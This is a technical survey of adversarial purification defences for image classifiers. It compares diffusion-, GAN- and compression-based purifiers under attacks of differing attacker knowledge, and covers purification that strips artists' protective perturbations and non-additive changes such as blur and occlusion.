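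Du and colleagues also provide some evidence that the quality of the generative model matters. They protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with versions of a simpler diffusion purifier trained on different image collections. Robust accuracy was 35% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 38% with one trained on a larger collection that includes CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. It was only 8% with a purifier trained on photographs of food, although clean accuracy was still 83%. The purifier evidently needs to have learned what the images should look like, which is consistent with the original argument.

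### Randomness and compression

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images farther from the clean originals, so it doesn't work by undoing the perturbation, at least not in the literal sense. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64 and lowered a measure of visual similarity. The same thing happened when they replaced the attack with random noise.

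Most of the extra distance comes from the purifier's random draws. Liu and Wei purified the same image with different draws, and slightly different images with the same draws. They estimated that the draws contributed about 170 times as much variance as the differences between the inputs.

This makes attacks hard to optimise, because a perturbation designed for one set of draws may fail on the next. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws. Liu and Wei measured the correlation between the resulting perturbations and the best ones they could find for the draws used in the test. It was only 0.17, compared with 0.08 for perturbations designed for one other set of draws.

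Liu and Wei then fixed the random draws, so that the attacker faced the same purifier that would process the image. Robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attack used the approximation that ignores purification in the gradient, so a better attack would probably have lowered accuracy further. They also cite another group that fixed the draws and measured 16.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

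Liu and Wei are partly right to regard the accuracy that remains with fixed draws as genuine and to attribute the rest to gradient masking. Their averaged attack left accuracy at 59.3%, while Du and colleagues used exact gradients to reduce it to 41.6% for a similar kind of diffusion model and a single purification run. The settings differ, but the weakness of Liu and Wei's attack probably explains much of the gap.

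But some of the protection from randomness may be real. A defender can make fresh draws after the image arrives, which the attacker can't know in advance, so a perturbation that works for only some draws will sometimes fail. This helps less if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, because one success may be enough. Averaging over 50 runs prevents this, but it makes an already slow defence 50 times slower. The 23.7% figure is for an attacker who knows the draws, and the 41.76% figure is for an attack on a system that averages over them.

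Liu and Wei explain the genuine part by compression. With fixed draws, the purifier f moves nearby images closer together. They measure this by the ratio

$$\frac{\|f(x_0+\eta)-f(x_0)\|_2}{\|\eta\|_2}$$

for small random changes η to a clean image x₀. When they used 10 steps of added noise, the changes kept 55% of their length and robust accuracy was 0.1%. At 100 steps, the changes kept 23% and accuracy was 23.7%, and at 150 steps the figures were 20% and 35.3%.

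If purification shrinks a perturbation to a quarter of its length, the attacker needs one about four times as large. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the unprotected classifier could withstand on each image, then used this scaling to predict the purified system's accuracy. For three versions of the diffusion process, they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The fit is good for such a simple model, though two predictions were too high, perhaps because the ratio describes random perturbations and an attacker can choose one that purification shrinks less.

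### Recent proposals

In *NADD* (January 2026), Nguyen, Ta and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by adding much more noise and then guiding the reverse process back towards the input. They choose a target at a random distance from the input, between a lower and an upper limit, because a result too close to the input copies the perturbation and one too far away may change category. At each early step, they mix the direction of this target into the diffusion model's own step.

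The guidance can reintroduce the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the guidance to the end of the process, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, so they stop it early. An attacker who knows this might design a perturbation that acts through the guided steps. Nguyen and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work.

Pei and colleagues found that perturbations mostly affect the fine detail in an image, whereas added noise damages coarse and fine structure alike. Their method, FreqPure, therefore copies some of the coarse structure from the attacked image and uses the diffusion model to regenerate the rest. This is sensible for existing attacks, but an attacker could respond by putting more of the perturbation into the coarse structure.

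The best-matched comparison uses CIFAR-10, the same type of classifier (WideResNet-28-10), perturbations up to 8/255, and PGD with 200 steps and averaged gradients.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| Lee and Kim's improved version | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| FreqPure | 92.2% | 59.4% | 77.4% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training, best of three | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |

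Each purifier did much better under AutoAttack than under PGD. An attacker can choose either, so robustness should be judged by the lower figure. On that measure, adversarial training scored 63.4%, about four points above the best purifier, NADD, at 59.5%. This comparison still overstates the robustness of some purifiers, because Pei and colleagues, like Lee and Kim, computed their gradients through a shortened reverse process. Nguyen and colleagues used a diffusion model with few enough steps to compute full gradients. The comparison also favors adversarial training in one respect, because that training prepared the classifier for this type of perturbation.

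NADD's headline result is 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 512 test images. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record, about two points above Lee and Kim's 42.15%. The lead may not be real, because *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 42.15% as a result under PGD, not AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored almost 12 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, so a PGD test on ImageNet could easily reverse the order.

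FreqPure's 59.77% on ImageNet is well above NADD's 44.23%, but it was measured under a 20-step PGD attack that used gradients from a shortened process. The published baselines are also inconsistent. Pei and colleagues report 56.84% for DiffPure under PGD on CIFAR-10, ten points more than Nguyen and colleagues report for the same classifier and limit. Neither ImageNet score is comparable with the 22% and 34% that Du and colleagues found when they attacked DiffPure using exact gradients.

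Other proposals lack part of what made purification attractive. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, cut purification time to about 0.2 seconds per image and report 58.4% accuracy against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. But they train the purifier on perturbations computed against a classifier, so it is no longer independent of the attack. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use models trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. They adjust the input so that its patches relate to one another as they would in a clean image, but their strongest version also needs further training with a classification loss.

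### Compression with realistic reconstructions

Räber and colleagues studied a defense that resembles purification but takes less computation. Before classification, an encoder compresses the image by discarding detail that people would hardly miss, perhaps including the perturbation, and a decoder reconstructs the image. Some decoders are designed only to stay close to the original, which often makes the result blurry. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that their outputs should have the same distribution as natural images, and they generate plausible texture where the encoder discarded it.

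Training a decoder with a discriminator, as in a GAN, is one way to make its output more realistic. Räber and colleagues compare a compression model called Hyperprior with HiFiC, a version trained with a GAN. On ImageNet at 4/255, the most effective attack on each reduced accuracy to 1.0% with Hyperprior and 11.8% with HiFiC. GAN training seems to have helped, but not nearly enough for a useful defence.

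Two other models, MRIC and CRDR, did better. Both have a setting that controls how realistic the reconstruction is. With 10 attack steps at 4/255, accuracy for MRIC was 39.0% at high realism and 26.7% at low realism, and for CRDR it was 34.5% and 16.3%. Räber and colleagues describe MRIC's decoder as a conditional generator but don't say whether either model was trained against a discriminator, so these results are weaker evidence about GANs.

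Ten steps were too few. In a longer test of CRDR on 5,000 images, accuracy at 4/255 kept falling as the attack continued.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The advantage of realism shrank from about 20 points to 12. Part of this advantage reflects better clean accuracy, which was 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low realism. But the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under the longest attack, 31% compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

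Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the difference. With larger perturbations of 16/255, the same attack reduced both versions to about 1% accuracy or less, so it had usable gradients. Hyperprior, by contrast, kept 79% accuracy under the ordinary white-box attack but lost almost all of it when the attacker used a substitute network to compute gradients, which is clear evidence of masking. The researchers' conclusion that realism makes attacks harder seems well supported for CRDR, but 19% is a low accuracy for a defence.

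Putting CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers that were already robust made every one of them less accurate under attack. Realistic reconstruction may therefore help ordinary classifiers with a weakness that robust training already addresses, while the loss of detail still harms robust ones.

None of this makes Defense-GAN a reliable defense. A compression decoder receives a detailed description of the image from its encoder, while Defense-GAN has to reconstruct the image from a code of a hundred numbers. HiFiC's results suggest that training with a discriminator can be useful in a purifier, but they don't show that projection onto a GAN's range is safe.

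### Changes along the data manifold

The objection about adversarial images in the generator's range applies less strongly to diffusion models. Unlike a perfect projector, DiffPure alters every image, because it adds noise. This can remove small changes even if they lead to another realistic image, but DiffPure mostly preserves larger changes of that kind. In the formula σ²/(σ² + s²), these are the changes in directions where natural images vary a lot.

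Liu and Wei reached the same conclusion for diffusion models by analysing how each reverse step stretches or shrinks small changes. They also tracked random perturbations of real images through the process, and these shrank quickly at first and then hardly at all. This is consistent with the early steps removing the part that points away from the data manifold and leaving the part along it. Their result shows that changes along the manifold can survive purification, but they did not search for adversarial images there, so it does not show how many of these changes would fool a classifier.

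Other observations fit this account. Räber and colleagues noticed that perturbations that succeeded against compression tended to follow the edges of objects instead of covering the whole picture evenly, and that the reconstructed images still looked realistic. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't repair changes to an image's colours, which they attribute to diffusion models' sensitivity to colour. But a photograph with altered colours may also be another plausible photograph, which the model would not correct.

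A better generative model can therefore prevent errors that come from unrealistic generated images, but not the classifier's mistakes on realistic ones. The evaluations of DiffPure don't separate these two kinds of error, so it is unclear how much of the 58% error rate on CIFAR-10 a better diffusion model could remove. Researchers could measure the two separately on artificial data with a known manifold, like the letters Stutz and colleagues used.

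## How the result depends on the attacker's knowledge and the kind of change

The same purifier can remove one perturbation and leave another of equal size largely intact. The result depends heavily on whether the attacker could take the purifier into account when making the perturbation. It also depends on whether the change is a small addition to the pixel values or a different operation, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it.

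### What it helps an attacker to know

The flat-case formulas for attacks on Defense-GAN also give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains by knowing the purifier. Let c = ‖Pw‖/‖w‖ be the fraction of the length of the classifier's weight vector w that remains after the projection P. An attack that ignores the projection changes the score by c² times as much as the best attack on the unprotected classifier. An attack that accounts for the projection changes it by c times as much, and random noise of the same length typically by only c/√n times as much.

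The table gives these fractions for an MNIST-sized image. In the middle column, the generator's range has 20 dimensions and is unrelated to the classifier, so c is about 0.16. The last column uses c = 0.68, which corresponds to the 1.46-fold increase in distortion that Athalye and colleagues measured.

| Perturbation | Range unrelated to the classifier | Range as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% | 2.4% |
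| Aimed at the classifier only | 2.6% | 47% |
| Aimed at the classifier and the projection | 16% | 68% |

If the generator's range is unrelated to the classifier, projection shortens a perturbation aimed at the classifier alone by as much as it shortens random noise. But a real generator's range is related to the classifier, and the last column suggests that nearly half the effect could survive even if the attacker did not know about the purifier. Hashemi and colleagues' best attack on Defense-GAN fits this, since they designed its perturbations without using the generator.

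### The same purifier against two attackers

The cleanest measurement comes from a purifier that doesn't use a GAN. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, look for a better image close to the one they receive. They add noise to a candidate image x, let a trained model denoise it, and measure how far the result is from x:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - \hat{x}(x+\sigma\xi)\big\|_2^2$$

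Here ξ is random noise, σ is its strength and x̂ is the denoised image. For small σ, R tends to be low where images are most probable, so minimising it moves the image towards a nearby peak of probability, much as PixelDefend is designed to do. The search stays within a fixed l2 radius of the input. It also avoids images where a slight change makes R rise steeply, because a sharp dip in R may only be an error in the model.

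Hoang and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the purifier always returned the same output for the same image. They tested the purifier on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. One attacker knew only the classifier, while the other also knew the purification step and the seed. Both took 20 steps of the same size.

| Search radius | No attack | Attacker knows the classifier | Attacker also knows the purifier and seed |
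|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

At radius 2, accuracy was almost 40 points lower when the attacker knew the purifier. The ranking of the three radii also reversed, so a tester who tried only the less informed attacker would choose radius 2, the least secure against the better informed one. A wider search loses some accuracy on clean images but leaves the attacker less control over the result. Part of the advantage of radius 3 may also come from the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues had trained partly on images purified at that radius.

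The 69.08% is impressive for an attack that leaves nothing hidden, since the best earlier result the paper cites for an attacker who knows the random draws is 39.16%. However, the attack ignores the purification step when it computes the gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, this approximation badly underestimated how vulnerable DiffPure and an older purifier were. Running the attack for 200 steps on 1,000 images lowered accuracy only a little, to 67.9%, but extra steps don't correct a misleading gradient. An attack with exact gradients might reduce accuracy much further, so the table may understate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

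*MimicGAN* reports a similar contrast for Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST. Against five attacks on the classifier alone, Defense-GAN kept between 66% and 79% accuracy. When the attack also targeted the GAN, Defense-GAN gave essentially no protection, with 27.3% accuracy compared with 26.9% for the unprotected classifier on the same images. The attacks differed in more than the attacker's knowledge, so the comparison between them is less exact than the one on CIFAR-10.

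### Perturbations that artists add to their own pictures

Some artists and photographers add small perturbations to pictures before publishing them, to disrupt AI models that would imitate the artist's style, reproduce a person's face or edit the picture without permission. Here the person adding the perturbation is the defender, and someone who uses purification to remove it is the attacker.

The order of events is also reversed. Attackers can study a classifier's purifier once the defender has installed it, but an artist has to publish the perturbed image before an imitator chooses how to purify it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that nobody can change the perturbation in a copy that someone has already downloaded, while the imitator can use any method, including one invented later. Protective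 perturbations are therefore a natural test of what happens when the perturbation is fixed before the purifier is chosen.

Protection tools mostly do badly in this test. Hönig and colleagues studied three of them on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They asked online workers to compare imitations based on purified pictures with imitations based on pictures that had never been protected. For each tool, workers preferred the imitations based on purified pictures in more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist, where 50% would mean no difference. The workers were not artists; most artists declined to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. Protection varied a good deal from artist to artist, and the tools gave artists no way to check how well their own work was protected.

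Later studies reached similar conclusions for other uses. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four protections for personal photographs. After purification, none of them prevented a model from reproducing the person's face. One perturbation was harder to remove than the others, but it had given little protection to begin with. The team gives detailed figures for only two people but says that others showed the same pattern.

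*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined six protections against unwanted image editing on 2,100 editing tasks. The protections worked against the model their designers had used to make them, but mostly failed after purification or against quite different editing models. Someone using an ordinary editing program could therefore defeat a protection without knowing it was there. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating perturbations as one layer of defence, alongside records of an image's origin and enforcement by online platforms.

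Someone who expects purification can try to design a perturbation that withstands it. After Hönig and colleagues reported weaknesses in Glaze, one of the tools they studied, its makers released a new version aimed at fixing them. This can help with new pictures, but copies already in circulation keep the old perturbation, and people who remove perturbations can adapt their methods again.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, target the purifier itself. They try to make purification damage the picture, so that imitations based on it look visibly wrong, rather than trying to get a perturbation through unchanged. They explain that this is hard because the purifier doesn't learn from the protected pictures, so the perturbation can't corrupt its training, and because the purifier's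 random draws change the output more than the perturbation does.

The gain was modest. On celebrity faces, the similarity between the imitations and the real person was 0.61 after purification, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for four earlier protections and 0.69 for unprotected photographs. Yang and colleagues also assumed full knowledge of the purifier, which a photographer can't count on having. As in the comparison by attacker knowledge, a perturbation survives better if its designer knows what will be used to remove it. None of these studies used a GAN as the purifier, so they are stronger evidence about the advantage of acting second than about projection in particular.

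### Blur, occlusion and distortion

So far, every attacked image has had the form x₀ + e, where e is a small perturbation. Many real changes work differently. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, occlusion covers part of the picture, and geometric distortion moves pixels to new positions. We can still define e as the difference between the changed image and the original, but it is then often large. On a 32 by 32 colour image, covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels can give e an l2 size of up to 12.1, about seven times the maximum for a perturbation limited to 8/255 per colour value.

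Projection can fail on blurred or rotated images in two ways. If the generator's training data included some images like these, its range probably contains similar ones, and projection will keep the blur or rotation. If its range contains nothing like the changed image, the nearest generated image may show a different subject, because a small rotation can alter more pixel values than a change of subject.

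*MimicGAN* demonstrates the second problem with a GAN trained on upright faces at a fixed scale. Plain projection was very sensitive to small rotations and changes of scale. It handled randomly missing pixels better, failing only when more than about 40% were missing, perhaps because scattered gaps are more like grain. Even an ordinary difference between two image collections can cause projection to lower accuracy. A classifier trained on MNIST was 81.6% accurate on digits from USPS, another handwritten collection, but only 61.7% accurate after plain projection onto the range of an MNIST generator.

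That paper's remedy is to search for the change as well as the image. A small network f̂ learns to imitate the change, and the method searches for codes z that make f̂(G(z)) match the pictures received. It needs several pictures with a similar change, because you can't tell from a single tilted face whether the photographer or the subject was leaning. About eight to ten pictures were usually enough.

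Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, apply the same idea to single images, using a diffusion model to judge which images are probable. They describe the attacked image as f(x, ε), where f is a type of change such as blur and ε contains its details, then search for both x and ε by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\sigma\xi)-x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\phi(\varepsilon) + \lambda_2\,\|x_{\text{adv}} - f(x,\varepsilon)\|_2^2$$

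The first term, in which D is the diffusion model's denoiser, favours natural images. The second penalises extreme changes, and the third requires the answer to be consistent with the attacked image x_adv. If f only adds ε and every ε is equally likely, the method reduces to making the image more probable, as some earlier purifiers do.

They tested it on 512 traffic sign images. In the standard version, the type of change is known in advance, while in the "joint" version it is known only to be one of the four in the table. The figures are robust accuracy.

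| Change | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure | NAPPure, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 57.4% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
| Occlusion | 13.7% | 46.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Distortion | 1.6% | 21.9% | 51.4% | 37.4% |
| Added perturbation, up to 24/255 | 3.1% | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Across the three non-additive changes, DiffPure averaged 43.2%, NAPPure 70.8% and the joint version 56.9%. DiffPure barely helped with blur and was weakest on distortion. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was smaller, and the joint version beat DiffPure by only one or two points on blur and distortion. Nan and colleagues suggest that traffic signs benefit more because recognising them depends on clear outlines.

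These accuracies are probably too high. Nan and colleagues measured 79.1% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against added perturbations of up to 8/255, whereas Du and colleagues reduced it to about 42% using exact gradients. The two teams used different diffusion models, but such a large gap suggests that Nan and colleagues' attacks were weak. Nan and colleagues' own method also needs careful tuning. Its accuracy on distorted signs ranged from 4% to 57% depending on the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which they chose separately for each experiment using attacked images. A defender who doesn't know what attack to expect can't tune the weights this way. DiffPure's low scores on distortion are more convincing, since a stronger attack could only lower them.

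### Accidental noise and deliberate attacks

Some uses only require removing accidental noise, such as the grain in a microscope image or an old photograph. This grain doesn't depend on which denoiser will be used, so tests with realistic random noise are appropriate, and the main risk is losing detail. The same is true of blur from an out-of-focus camera, except that the denoiser has to be built for blur.

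A filter that blocks banned images, or a lock that opens when it recognises a face, has to meet a higher standard because some people gain by fooling it and can keep trying while the purifier stays the same. The relevant figure is the accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole system, which is 48% rather than 88% for Hoang and colleagues' purifier at radius 2.

Some systems face both accidental damage and deliberate attacks. A car that reads traffic signs has to cope with dirt and motion blur, but someone could also attach a printed patch or a distorting film to a sign. Tests on common kinds of damage are useful for the accidental cases, but an attacker can pick a rare kind or combine several. When Nan and colleagues applied weaker versions of all four changes at once, DiffPure's accuracy on traffic signs was 30.0%, and the joint version of their own method reached 54.5%.
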